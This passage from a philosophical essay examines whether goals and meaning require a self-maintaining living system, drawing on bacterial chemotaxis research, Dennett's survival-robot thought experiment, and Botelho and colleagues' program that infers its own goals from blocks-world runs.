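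Froese and Ziemke add a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. If it crosses the middle, it stops being cognitive by the new standard, and if it crosses back, it becomes cognitive again. Yet nothing about the robot has changed, and only the experimenter has any reason to prefer one side. They conclude that a limit imposed from outside is arbitrary for the robot. They take the same view of robots with a built-in "value system", a signal that rewards some behaviour. In their opinion, such a system only complicates the connection between the robot's sensors and motors.

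The example is convincing when the rule exists only in the experimenter's notebook. It is less convincing if the robot has a sensor for the middle of the table, turns back whenever it gets there, and learns to avoid whatever pushes it across. The rule then considerably affects what the robot does. Froese and Ziemke would say it still makes no difference to how things go for the robot, but this assumes things can go well or badly only for something that maintains itself.

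People's goals can also come from outside. A girl whose parents make her practise the piano may come to love it and go on playing after they have stopped caring. So a goal that somebody else first set can become a person's own. Froese and Ziemke can accept this, because their deeper criterion is that only a system that generates its own identity can own its goals, and the girl is already such a system. The example of the table then illustrates their criterion but doesn't establish it.

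They call this self-generation "constitutive autonomy" and treat both it and adaptivity as necessary for sense-making. They expressly don't claim that the two are sufficient for being an agent with intentions, and they expect further research to add requirements. They therefore rely less on the bacterium than Thompson and Stapleton do, and more on the claim that both conditions are necessary.

Froese and Ziemke want engineers to build machines with goals. They think an engineer should design an environment in which an agent forms and maintains itself, instead of designing the agent. They call this the "hard problem of enactive AI", and they think it rules out the usual methods, including selecting robots by simulated evolution, because that too starts from individuals that a designer has specified. They demand that the designer have no direct influence on the agent.

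This last demand doesn't fit well with the rest of their theory. In a footnote they praise the concept of autopoiesis for identifying living things by what kind of system they are, regardless of where they came from. If chemists assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, it would starve without sugar like any other bacterium. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter that an engineer influenced how a machine began if the machine then keeps itself going.

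Froese and Ziemke also reply to Dreyfus's 2007 demand for a model of the human body. They argue that a detailed copy of a body wouldn't explain why having that body makes things significant. They would rather find the conditions that any body must meet, and then build the simplest system that meets them. This is more sensible than copying a person. But they concede that a fully metabolising artefact is impractical and perhaps impossible to design, so even the simplest system might be very hard to make.

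They also expect a practical benefit. A homeostatic machine protects certain variables but not the mechanism that protects them. Ashby's homeostat, for example, could not repair one of its own switches if it broke. A system that continually regenerated its whole organisation would maintain the protective mechanism as well. Engineers could test this prediction without deciding whether anything matters to the system.

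Froese has since helped to explore a less demanding possibility, artificial agents whose values would come from self-sustaining patterns of sensing and movement (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese 2022, *The Problem of Meaning*).

### Wheeler's objections

The philosopher Michael Wheeler, whose work on robotics, like Dreyfus's, draws on Heidegger, doubted that a theory of mind has to begin with life. Froese and Ziemke cite him for the view that the right kind of robot, one that continually interacts with its surroundings, is all we need to explain how behaviour can fit what is relevant in a situation. If so, life may have given animals this ability without being necessary for it.

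Wheeler divided the problem of relevance into acting sensibly within one context and switching to another. A waiter does the first when he steps around a chair with a tray of glasses, and has to do the second when the fire alarm goes off. Froese and Ziemke answer that a self-maintaining system solves the first problem because its needs give it a context from the start, so it never has to sort through neutral facts. They add that adaptivity solves the second, because an adaptive system can change how it deals with its surroundings when conditions change.

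This was more a hope than an established explanation of intelligent behaviour. The waiter's need to stay alive may explain why he leaves when the alarm rings, but not how he knows which table ordered the soup. Wheeler's view is more plausible here, but it doesn't settle whether anything matters to the robot. Froese and Ziemke accept that a model of a robot's interactions can capture how relevance functions in its behaviour, but deny that the model captures what things mean to the robot itself. The two sides are partly explaining different things.

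Thompson and Stapleton have a similar disagreement with Andy Clark, a leading defender of the extended mind thesis. As far as cognition is concerned, Clark defines the body as whatever carries out actions, brings perception and movement together, and helps to solve problems by making use of the world. On this view, it is an accident that human bodies also metabolise. Thompson and Stapleton object that this leaves out emotion, through which the body regulates itself. They also object that models based on information processing describe a system by its inputs and outputs, don't explain autonomy, "and hence cannot explain cognition". The point about emotion is fair, but the second objection will persuade only people who already believe that cognition requires autonomy.

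Wheeler also raised a difficulty about where the mind is. If an organism has a mind because it produces itself inside a boundary it makes, the mind seems to stop at that boundary. Otto's notebook could then never be part of his mind. Froese reports that Wheeler suspected Maturana and Varela's theory of such "internalism", and grants that the suspicion had some basis. Maturana and Varela had compared a living system to a submarine whose navigator has spent his life on board. He reads the instruments and adjusts the controls, but beaches and reefs exist only for someone watching from outside.

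Thompson and Stapleton reply to Wheeler that autonomy, not autopoiesis as such, connects life with mind. Autopoiesis requires a system to produce its own spatial boundary, whereas autonomy requires only a network that sustains itself, which may extend beyond the skin. They add that cognition is a relation between the organism and its surroundings, so it isn't located in the organism. To illustrate this, they quote Di Paolo's comparison with a baby, whom nobody could identify as a twin by inspecting the baby alone.

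They also describe how a body can take outside things into itself. Some insects breathe under water using a layer of air that they trap with tiny hairs and that works as a gill. A blind man who is used to his cane feels the pavement at the end of it and hardly notices the cane. Thompson and Stapleton count something outside the body as part of a cognitive system only if the body uses it in this "transparent" way. Whether Otto's notebook qualifies depends on how he experiences it.

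This is a good answer to the charge that enactivism confines the mind to the organism, but it also weakens the connection between mind and life. Maturana and Varela had defined living things by autopoiesis, so as long as mind required autopoiesis, it required life by definition. If mind requires autonomy instead, it requires life only if nothing but living things can be autonomous, and that has to be shown. Thompson and Stapleton say that nothing in principle restricts autonomy to self-producing cells. Their defense of enactivism against Wheeler therefore gives up the easiest argument for the conclusion that Botelho and colleagues attribute to them.

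## Testing the 2009 example: how bacteria find sugar

According to Thompson and Stapleton, sugar means something to a bacterium because the bacterium's metabolism runs on it. That explains why sugar is good for the cell, but not what makes the cell swim towards it. For the swimming to count as sense-making, it should depend in some way on what the sugar does for the cell. Biologists call movement along a chemical gradient "chemotaxis". They have studied it since the 1960s, mostly in *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, and can explain much of it in that species molecule by molecule.

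### How a cell climbs a gradient

*E. coli* swims with six to eight flagella, stiff threads that small motors turn like corkscrews. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a roughly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" on the spot, then sets off in a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* (Othmer, Xin and Xue, 2013) gives the average run as about one second and the average tumble as about a tenth of a second. The cell can't steer towards anything and can only change how soon it tumbles.

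An attractant is a chemical that bacteria gather around. When its concentration rises, bacteria go longer before their next tumble. Hazelbauer (2012) outlines the steps in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*.

1. Molecules of the attractant, such as the amino acid serine, bind to receptors, which are proteins that reach through the cell's membrane.
2. The receptors make CheA, an enzyme attached to their inner ends, less active.
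3. CheA normally passes phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY, so less CheY now carries phosphate.
4. CheY with phosphate binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. With less of it about, the motors go on turning counterclockwise and the run continues.

This takes a fraction of a second. A slower process then cancels the effect. One enzyme attaches chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors at a steady rate, and each tag makes CheA more active. Another enzyme removes the tags, and it works faster when CheA is more active. So when serine makes CheA less active, tags build up until CheA returns to its usual level of activity, even though the serine is still there.

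The number of tags then matches the current amount of serine. If the amount changes, the tags take about four seconds to adjust, and during that time they reflect how much serine there was a moment ago. Biologists call this the cell's memory. Adjusting the tags also keeps the system sensitive, so *E. coli* can respond to aspartate, another amino acid, across a hundred-thousandfold range of concentrations.

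As a result, the cell delays its next tumble if there is more attractant now than a few seconds ago. A decrease in attractant can make the cell tumble sooner, but Othmer and colleagues note that most decreases a cell encounters in the wild are too gradual to have this effect.

Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second along a channel so narrow that it can only go towards the source of the attractant or away from it. The concentration is 100 units where the cell starts and rises by 1 unit every 10 micrometres towards the source.

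1. The cell happens to head towards the source. After one second the concentration is 102, but the tags still match a lower one. The tumble comes late, the run lasts two seconds, and the cell covers 40 micrometres.
2. After the tumble it happens to head away. The concentration falls, nothing delays the next tumble, and the run lasts the usual one second. The cell loses 20 micrometres.
3. After ten runs, five in each direction, the cell is 5 × 40 − 5 × 20 = 100 micrometres closer to the source, and the concentration is 110.

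The cell sets off in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one, and gets closer to the source because its runs in the right direction last longer. Accounts of the example wrongly suggest that it tumbles until it faces the source and then swims there. The rule doesn't depend on whether the attractant is food or whether the cell is short of food.

### Adler's experiments of 1969

In the 1960s many biologists thought that bacteria find food by sensing the energy they get from it. Julius Adler, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, tested this idea against the alternative that they detect the chemical itself. He published the results as "Chemoreceptors in Bacteria" in *Science* in December 1969. Lecuit's lecture slides, *Chemotaxis 1*, reproduce several pages of the paper.

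Adler filled a thin glass tube with a solution of the chemical, pushed the open end into a liquid full of bacteria, and waited an hour. Some of the chemical seeped out and formed a gradient. He then rinsed the outside of the tube, spread its contents on a plate, and counted the colonies the next day to find how many bacteria had swum in.

Some foods did not attract the bacteria. *E. coli* can live on glycerol alone, yet glycerol drew no more bacteria into the tube than a solution without it. Serine attracted them strongly. One of the main ways *E. coli* uses serine is to convert it into pyruvate, which it readily burns, but pyruvate didn't attract them. If they had been responding to the energy they get from serine, pyruvate should have attracted them too. The bacteria still gathered around other attractants when pyruvate was present, so it wasn't simply disrupting their swimming.

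Adler also found the reverse, that *E. coli* is attracted to chemicals it cannot use as food. The bacterium needs three enzymes to use the sugar galactose. He tested one strain with defects in all three genes for these enzymes and another that lacked the genes. Neither strain could use galactose, but both were strongly attracted to it. He had purified the galactose first, so traces of glucose probably don't explain the result. Chemicals similar to known attractants also attracted the bacteria, even when the cells could hardly use them. Researchers still rely on such substitutes. For instance, *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) lists serine and methylaspartate as attractants. Methylaspartate resembles aspartate, but *E. coli* can barely use it for energy.

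Other mutants used a chemical normally but no longer gathered around it. Two years earlier, Adler, John Armstrong and Margaret Dahl had isolated 40 mutants that could swim but didn't respond to gradients. One that they studied closely grew at the normal rate and ate the serine around it, but swam at random.

Adler concluded that extensive metabolism of a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to attract bacteria. Hazelbauer, who had joined Adler's laboratory in 1968, infers that the cell responds because it recognises the chemical, not because the chemical benefits it.

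### What the mutants do to the example

These experiments don't contradict Thompson and Stapleton's point that sugar matters only in relation to an organism. The galactose mutants illustrate it, since galactose is food for their parents but not for them. But the mutants still swim towards it. In a tube with galactose at one end and nothing they could use as food, they would collect at that end and starve.

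An enactivist could answer that the mutants are making a mistake. A person's tongue also responds to a calorie-free sweetener, and nobody infers that food doesn't matter to people. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Adler showed that sugar has no meaning for bacteria. However, a normal cell uses the same receptors as the mutants, and those receptors work the same way whether or not the cell later digests the galactose. So the fact that a normal cell swims towards galactose is no evidence that it registers what galactose does for it.

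The result is harder to reconcile with adaptivity, which requires a cell to register how its own condition is changing. The galactose receptor detects how much galactose is outside, whatever state the cell is in. This usually keeps the cell fed. A cell that monitored its own reserves and sought food when they ran low would usually stay fed too, but only that kind of monitoring fits the definition well.

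### Whether *E. coli* eats sucrose

The sugar in the example is sucrose, ordinary table sugar, and many strains of *E. coli* can't use it. *The Trehalose Phosphotransferase System (PTS) in E. coli W* reports that about half of wild strains can use sucrose. *The Scr and Csc pathways for sucrose utilization co-exist in E. coli* reports that roughly a third of strains from patients and healthy carriers can. In one of the known systems, a cell needs a protein that brings the sucrose in and an enzyme that splits it into glucose and fructose.

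Adler's normal bacteria were K-12, the standard laboratory strain, which does not ferment sucrose. *Global population structure, genomic diversity and carbohydrate fermentation characteristics* uses K-12 as the negative control in a test for sucrose fermentation, meaning the strain expected not to ferment it. *Generation of an E. coli platform strain for improved sucrose utilization* names strain W as the only well-known harmless strain that grows on sucrose.

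This is more a mistake in the choice of sugar than an objection. It even helps Thompson and Stapleton a little, because the same molecule is food for strain W but not for K-12. They could replace sucrose with glucose, which feeds K-12 and attracts it. But they can't assume that a bacterium swims towards whatever it can eat, since Adler's bacteria grew on pyruvate but didn't swim towards it.

### Cells that respond to their own energy

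Adler's results do not hold for all bacteria, or even for all *E. coli* behavior. In "energy taxis", a cell responds to changes in its own energy supply. *Characterization of CetA and CetB, a bipartite energy taxis system* contrasts this with classical chemotaxis, in which the cell senses a chemical directly and independently of metabolism.

When *E. coli* burns food, it passes electrons along a chain of molecules in its membrane, usually to oxygen. This builds up a surplus of protons outside the cell. Their tendency to flow back in, called the proton motive force, drives the flagellar motors and much else, much as water behind a dam drives a turbine. Two receptors monitor the process.

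- Aer carries a small molecule that gains or loses electrons depending on the state of the chain.
- Tsr, which also binds serine, responds to changes in the proton motive force. According to *Bacterial aerotaxis*, a larger jump in this force makes the cell swim smoothly for longer.

*Sensing the Reducing Power to Determine the Cell Fate* describes CheA and CheY as common to both kinds of taxis, so the same machinery then turns the signal into swimming. The two kinds differ in what triggers it. A cell that swims towards oxygen in this way does so because the oxygen has changed how its metabolism is running. If something kept the cell from using the oxygen, the attraction would disappear.

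Energy taxis also casts doubt on Adler's use of glycerol as an example of a food that doesn't attract bacteria. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, report that the microbiologist Igor Zhulin and his collaborators saw *E. coli* gather around glycerol at concentrations similar to those Adler had tried. They add that *E. coli*'s responses to proline and succinate also depend on metabolism. The evidence from the galactose mutants still stands, because energy taxis can't explain why a cell swims towards a sugar it can't use.

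In the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, the results are nearly the opposite of Adler's. Imitations of a food that the cell can't use do not attract it. If researchers block the metabolism of one attractant, the cell stops responding to it but still responds to the others. If the cell already has another food to metabolize, it responds to none of the attractants that researchers have studied. One would expect these results if the cell is guided by its energy supply. A more recent example is *Campylobacter jejuni*, a frequent cause of food poisoning. *Campylobacter jejuni uses energy taxis and a dehydrogenase enzyme for l-fucose chemotaxis* explains its attraction to the sugar fucose by energy taxis together with a metabolic enzyme.

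An experiment from March 2026 extends the evidence to how bacteria avoid harm. Bhattarai, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Aer is a bidirectional redox sensor mediating negative chemotaxis to antibiotic-induced ROS*, found that Aer also makes *E. coli* swim away from oxidising conditions, including those that arise when certain antibiotics cause a build-up of reactive forms of oxygen, which can damage a cell. Aer responds to a chemical change that these antibiotics have in common, so the cell doesn't need a separate receptor for each one. Aer comes much closer to Thompson and Stapleton's picture than the galactose receptor does.

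Aer still doesn't register how well the cell is doing overall. It responds to the chemical state of one small molecule. If a poison stopped the cell from making proteins but left the electron chain running perfectly, Aer would not detect the harm. If the poison sped up the chain, the cell might well swim towards it. Energy is a good guide to survival because a cell that runs out of it dies, but cells can also die from other causes.

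### A model without receptors

Egbert and colleagues asked how far metabolism could guide a cell with no receptors. They distinguish metabolism-dependent chemotaxis, in which metabolism influences the signalling pathway, from "metabolism-based" chemotaxis, in which a product of metabolism acts on the motors directly. Their computer model simulates the second kind.

Each simulated cell contains a catalyst that drives a reaction making more of itself from a raw material and a source of energy. The catalyst also decays, so a cell without supplies gradually loses it. The more catalyst a cell contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A well-fed cell therefore tumbles almost constantly and stays where it is, while a hungry one wanders, running and tumbling only now and then. This reverses *E. coli*'s usual rule, which is to run for longer when conditions improve. The simulated rule is closer to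 that of Ashby's homeostat, which kept changing its settings until it was stable.

Egbert and colleagues spread 100 such cells evenly over a square and ran the simulation under several conditions.

1. With both supplies concentrated in one place, the cells gathered there.
2. When a second pair of supplies was available everywhere, they no longer gathered around the first. They already had enough to keep them tumbling.
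3. With a different food in each of two corners, the cells collected in both. Halfway through, Egbert and colleagues added a chemical that made one food unusable, and the cells left that corner but not the other.
4. When a poison that blocked the reaction spread from one point, the cells moved away from it, although they had no means of detecting the poison itself.
5. One food was usable only by cells that had first picked up another substance from a strip on the far side of the square. It attracted those cells and no others.

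In a last experiment, the raw material became more plentiful in one direction and the energy source in another, and there was also a patch of poison. The cells collected where the combination let the reaction run well enough, not where either supply was greatest. Egbert and colleagues point out that a cell of this kind could also cope with two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A cell that relied on receptors would need special machinery to do that.

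The second and third results match what biologists had seen in *Azospirillum*, and the fourth matches the way some real bacteria avoid chemicals that block their metabolism. But Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction rates by hand to produce the behaviour they were interested in. In the model, the food never runs out and swimming uses no energy. They call the model a proof of concept, and it is a good one, because it shows that a cell can respond to how its surroundings affect its metabolism with very little machinery, though it doesn't show that any bacterium works this way.

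Fumarate, an intermediate product of *E. coli*'s own metabolism, may be a natural counterpart to the catalyst in the model. Like the catalyst, it acts on the switch of the flagellar motor and makes clockwise rotation more likely. When Egbert and colleagues wrote, no one had tested whether any cell finds food this way.

They say that the catalyst doesn't strictly have to make more of itself, because a simple reaction that turned food into something that causes tumbling would produce much of the same behaviour. This matters for the argument from survival because it means that the cells in the model find food by responding to a product of using it, and self-production contributes little. A machine that burned fuel and slowed down as its exhaust became more concentrated could do something similar without rebuilding any of its parts.

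Relying on metabolism alone also has drawbacks. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple versions of both strategies in another model and found situations in which each fails to keep the cell alive. A cell that could switch between them did better at combining the two kinds of information. He based the idea on evidence that the bacteria *E. coli* and *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* have both kinds of mechanism.

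### Where evolution supplies the link

Most of *E. coli*'s attractants are useful to it, and this is no coincidence. Cells whose receptors happened to respond to galactose presumably ended up near food more often and left more descendants. That would explain why *E. coli* has the receptor, and metabolism is part of the explanation because the ancestors had to be able to use galactose as food. But this history doesn't act on the cell as it swims. If a mutation removes the enzymes that metabolize galactose but leaves the receptor, the cell still swims toward the sugar even though it can no longer use it, and only selection over later generations could correct this.

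Aer also evolved, but it responds to how the individual cell's metabolism is running at the moment. If a chemical stops yielding energy, Aer stops drawing the cell toward it within that cell's lifetime.

Nobody can yet say how *E. coli*'s attractants divide between the two arrangements, because the list of what it responds to is incomplete. In October 2025, Shah, Xu and Sourjik added a new class, some of the building blocks of DNA, in *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides*. At least for galactose, the evidence is clear that the attraction doesn't depend on the cell's present metabolism. A bacterium swimming towards oxygen would therefore give enactivists a better example of one that responds to what a substance does for it. Whether either kind of mechanism leaves room for a goal is a separate dispute.

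## 1987 to 2019: the reply that simple organisms only follow rules

A mutant of *E. coli* that can't use galactose still swims towards it, because its ancestors evolved the receptor. In his essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett made a broader argument from evolution, about human goals. Many philosophers held that machines have only derived goals, because engineers build them to serve human purposes. Dennett replied that human goals must then be derived too, since natural selection "built" people to serve their genes.

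### Dennett's survival robot

Dennett begins with a drinks machine made to accept American quarters. Suppose someone moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as a quarter. The machine accepts both coins. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States, while accepting a quarter is a mistake in Panama, though nothing inside the machine has changed. What counts as a mistake depends on what people use the machine for, so the meaning of its internal states is derived from that use.

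Dennett's opponents, among them Jerry Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske, agreed about the machine but said that people are different. Dennett therefore imagined a far more capable machine. A man wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. He can't count on his descendants to look after it, and if he leaves it in one place, somebody may build a motorway there. So he puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger.

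The man will be unconscious for about four centuries, so the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have built robots for the same purpose, it will have to compete or form alliances with them. It may start projects that take a hundred years, and another robot may persuade it to abandon the man for some other cause. Dennett's opponents would have to say that the robot's goals still derive from the man's wish to reach 2401.

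Dennett then applies the same reasoning to people. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes can't look for food or run from a fire, so they depend on a body that can, as the sleeper depends on the robot. The robot can pursue aims that do nothing for the sleeper, just as a celibate monk pursues aims that do nothing for his genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's goals are still derived, so are the monk's.

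In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed this idea as too radical, when the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But one can accept the biology and still doubt the conclusion. The robot's goals can derive from the sleeper's because the sleeper wants something. Since genes want nothing and natural selection has no foresight, as Dennett himself stressed, it is unclear whose purposes human goals could derive from. His argument is more convincing in the other direction. If people have goals of their own even though a blind process shaped them, then being shaped by engineers doesn't by itself show that a machine has none.

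Enactivists can distinguish the monk from the robot without appealing to how either came about. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) reverse the usual evolutionary account of function. On that account, pumping blood is the heart's function because selection favoured hearts that pumped it. They reply that selection favoured such hearts because pumping blood already helped the animals that had them. On their view, an organism's standards come from its present organisation, whatever its history. The monk's body has to keep rebuilding itself, while the robot would presumably stand idle but intact if its batteries ran out. This answers Dennett only for people who already accept that having goals depends on this difference.

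Dretske took a middle position. He told Dennett that a new artefact would have no meaning of its own but might acquire some by learning. Fodor objected that nobody can say exactly when the learning ends and the meaning is settled. This objection is weak, since there is also no exact moment when a boy becomes a man, but Dretske still needed to explain why learning should make the difference.

### Whether purpose is only an appearance

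Dennett was willing to speak of goals in both robots and people. Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne proposed that organisms can be directed at things without representing them, which they called "Ur-intentionality". A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly would be directed at the fly without having any thought about flies. In *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, Abramova and Villalobos (2015) reply that even the simplest directedness of organisms is something observers ascribe to them.

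One sign of it is supposed to be that organisms respond to some things and not to others. Abramova and Villalobos point out that water also mixes with wine but not with oil. Organisms stay what they are through these interactions, but so does an iron bowl, which is still a bowl after damp air rusts it. Abramova and Villalobos take the second sign, directedness, more seriously, and use a series of cases to explain it as a complicated form of stability.

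1. If someone tilts a cube slightly and lets go, it drops back flat. A pendulum returns to the centre from whichever side someone pulls it. Ashby remarked that a medieval scientist would have said that the pendulum "seeks the centre".
2. A thermostat also returns to a fixed state, but it uses feedback to do so.
3. A greenhouse can keep temperature, humidity, ventilation and light steady, each more or less independently.
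4. Ashby's homeostat can change its own connections when its ordinary feedback fails.
5. An animal has many such mechanisms, and they affect one another. It also disintegrates if it stops exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings.

When an animal runs short of water, these mechanisms set it moving until the shortage ends. Someone who sees it get up, walk to the kitchen and drink naturally thinks it went there in order to drink. Abramova and Villalobos consider this as understandable, and as misleading, as the impression that the sun goes round the earth. Once astronomers understood why the sun seems to move, they stopped using its movement to explain the length of the day. Biologists who understand the mechanism should likewise stop using the purpose to explain what the animal does.

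But astronomers rejected the sun's daily journey because they had found that the earth turns instead. Finding feedback in an animal doesn't rule out purpose in the same way, because the animal could use feedback to look for water. Abramova and Villalobos have shown that stability can look like purpose where there is none, as with the pendulum. They still need a further reason to say that the animal has no purpose, especially since the thirsty animal in the kitchen could be a person.

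They allow that people have intentionality. They think it belongs to language, which arises when organisms repeatedly affect one another's behaviour, but they only sketch how this would work. It would seem to follow that a thirsty toddler who can't yet speak or understand language only appears to want water, and most parents would reject the theory rather than accept that.

Abramova and Villalobos take another argument from Maturana. What an animal sees affects how it moves, and how it moves affects what it sees, so its senses and muscles form a loop with the world. An observer outside the animal thinks of its behaviour as directed at the world. An observer standing in the gap between two of its nerve cells might equally regard the gap as the world, and everything else as directed at it. The loop does allow both descriptions, but the animal's food and water are outside its body, so its needs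 give an enactivist some reason to prefer the ordinary one.

Maturana compares an organism to a boat drifting without oars or rudder, on a course that wind and waves determine at every moment. *Evolving Enactivism*, a blog post defending Ur-intentionality, replies to such pictures that there are other options besides merely reacting to stimuli and mentally representing things. It cites a 2017 article by Fulda for a middle ground in which organisms act adaptively without representing anything. Such a middle ground is possible, but its defenders still have to explain either what a bacterium does beyond what its chemistry makes it do, or why it can act without doing anything more.

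### The comparison of bacteria with programs

Botelho and colleagues also think that the meaning of a bacterium's behaviour exists only for an observer. Unlike Abramova and Villalobos, they use this point to defend machines against the argument from survival.

1. A bacterium's state and surroundings, together with natural forces, completely determine what it does.
2. The same is true of a program, if its instructions count among the forces.
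3. Critics of artificial intelligence hold that the meaning of a program's behaviour is only in the head of an observer.
4. A bacterium is the same kind of system, so the meaning of its behaviour is also only in an observer's head.
5. Metabolism is therefore not required for intrinsic meaning.
6. Living beings without meanings of their own evolved into living beings that have them, so programs might develop such meanings too.

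The fourth step doesn't follow, because Froese and Ziemke denied meaning to programs on the grounds that a designer imposes a program's goals and that the program doesn't produce and maintain itself. A bacterium can be as fully determined as a program and still differ from it in both respects, just as a heart and a stone both obey the laws of physics but only the heart pumps blood. The step would follow if the critics' reason had been that programs follow rules in the sense that a planet does.

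Botelho and colleagues write that simple living beings and programs "do not in fact have goals" and just do what the forces acting on them make them do. They also think people's actions are causally determined, so the same reasoning implies that a woman who saves for ten years to buy a house has no goal either.

They could accept this, because they say it doesn't matter whether a system really has goals as long as it sees itself as having them. But they also describe more sophisticated systems that adopt goals and act on them. If a fully determined system can do that, then being determined is no reason to deny that a bacterium has goals, though there may be other reasons, such as its simplicity.

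Botelho and colleagues also appeal to Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The usefulness of such a description doesn't prove that it is literally true or false. People can predict what a thermostat will do by describing it as wanting the room at 20 degrees. Treating a neighbour as hungry likewise helps to predict that he will go to the kitchen, but he may really be hungry.

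If nothing has intrinsic meaning for a bacterium, the sufficiency claim is false, because a bacterium must act to stay in existence and yet has no goals of its own. The necessity claim could still be true, just as cars with petrol engines need petrol even though a car with petrol but no engine won't run. Botelho and colleagues miss this when they write that the meaning lies in the observer's mind, "and hence metabolism is not a requisite". Bacteria may lack something else, perhaps a nervous system, that produces meaning only in a creature that also metabolises. Froese and Ziemke hold a view of this kind, since they think any higher form of meaning must rest on metabolism.

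The reply makes the necessity claim harder to defend, because the bacterium was supposed to show, in the simplest case, how the need to survive gives rise to meaning. Without that example, a defender has to explain what metabolism contributes in more complex creatures. The argument from evolution in the sixth step is less useful because, although it shows that following physical rules needn't prevent a line of creatures from developing meanings of their own, every creature in that line was alive.

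Botelho and colleagues also answer the demand that a program should produce itself. They say that living beings don't create all their own processes, because they don't create the electrical and gravitational forces that drive them. But enactivists never claimed that living beings create those forces, and a living being can produce itself without creating them, just as a baker can make his own bread without creating heat. Botelho had earlier worked with Esteves on a program that would build and maintain all its own parts from an initial "zygote". That comes closer to what enactivists ask for, but critics can still object that someone programmed the zygote, as Botelho and his colleagues acknowledge.

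### How a program can see itself as having goals

Botelho and colleagues think they can avoid the dispute about real goals, because a program need only see itself as having goals, even if its behaviour results entirely from instructions. It must also know what it can do and what stands in its way, because a system that could always achieve its goals would have nothing to be concerned about.

They divide such a system into three parts. The "executor" carries out a task without any representation of a goal. The "observer" receives the same sensor data, watches the executor, and works out what it seems to be aiming at. The "adopter" uses these results to change the system's future behaviour. They hope that it will one day also produce feelings.

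In the robot that welds car doors, for example, the executor welds an outer panel to each door and then fits the door to a car, because its program contains those instructions in that order. After watching this many times, the observer concludes that the robot behaves as if it wanted the panels welded and the doors fitted. It can then explain that the robot picks up the welding torch as a means to welding, not as a goal in itself. It also discovers that the welding has to come first, because the robot can't reach the panel once the door is on the car. A fault in the welding station now counts as bad, while a scratch on the car's engine counts as neither good nor bad because it doesn't affect the robot's supposed goals.

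This robot is imaginary, but Botelho and colleagues wrote the observer's algorithms and tested them in a simulated world with three toy blocks, A, B and C, and four places on a table. From each of the 120 possible starting arrangements, the executor moved one block at a time until A was on B and B was on C, at any of the four places. The algorithms then learned from the records of these runs.

- **Goals.** The algorithm takes the facts that hold at the end of every run and leaves out those that never change, such as that A is a block. If one run ends with the stack at the first place and another with the stack at the third, the location drops out. What remains is that A is on B, B is on C, and nothing is on A.
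- **Preconditions and effects.** To find the preconditions of a move, the algorithm looks for what was true every time the executor made a move of that kind. It learned that a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it and its destination is clear. It finds the effects by comparing the states before and after the move.
- **Precedence.** The algorithm looks for facts that always come before others even though no single move requires it. It found that B must be on C before A goes on B for good, since the executor can't move B while A is on top of it.
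- **Contribution.** Each move counts as useful if it achieved a goal or brought about something that a later move needed.

In one run, A started on C. The executor moved A onto B, moved A from B to the table, put B onto C, and finally put A back onto B. The observer's explanation of the second move was, in effect, that it cleared B so that B could go onto C. This is right, and the program can account for a whole run by chaining such explanations together. But the executor could have saved a move by putting A straight on the table. By Botelho and colleagues' definition, the first move even achieved a goal, because it put A on B, although the next move undid it.

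They report that the algorithms learned all the concepts correctly. In a small test of the adopter, they gave the learned goals and descriptions of moves to a planning program, which found a better sequence. So the observer's knowledge was accurate enough to improve the system's behaviour.

The test was easy in several ways. The program had complete and accurate information about the blocks, every move had the same effects each time, and the observer always knew when a run had ended and that it had succeeded. The program's sensors already report the world in useful facts such as "A is on B", and Botelho and colleagues also had to give it the idea of two things being different, though they say it starts "with nothing at all". They plan to relax some of these conditions, and the program might well pass a harder test, but that would not show whether it has learned anything about goals of its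 own.

### Whether a self-description makes anything matter

The first doubt concerns the third "goal", that nothing is on A, which is true at the end of every run only because there is no fourth block to put on top. Botelho and colleagues accept that it may be a side effect and suggest experiments that could separate true goals from such unavoidable outcomes. But the algorithm would also find a goal in a pendulum. From records of many swings, it would detect that the pendulum always ends up at the centre and, like Ashby's medieval scientist, infer that the pendulum behaves as if it wanted to be there. Botelho and colleagues can reply that a pendulum never forms this opinion about itself, but then forming the opinion must be what separates a system with goals from a pendulum.

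It is doubtful that the opinion can do so. The observer learned from 120 files of recorded moves. Given the same files from a different robot, it would have produced the same conclusions about that robot. The conclusions become the system's view of itself only because the observer and the executor belong to one system, and this is clearest when the adopter uses them to guide what that system does next. The label "goal" adds nothing to this, since the algorithms would have worked the same way if the programmers had called the same list of facts "usual endings".

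People can also be wrong about their own goals. A medical student may have believed since childhood that she wants to be a doctor, and then realise that only her father ever wanted it. Her belief was sincere and affected how she saw her exams, but it didn't make the goal hers. A dog can presumably want its dinner without seeing itself as an animal with goals. Together, these examples suggest that wanting something and seeing oneself as wanting it can each occur without the other.

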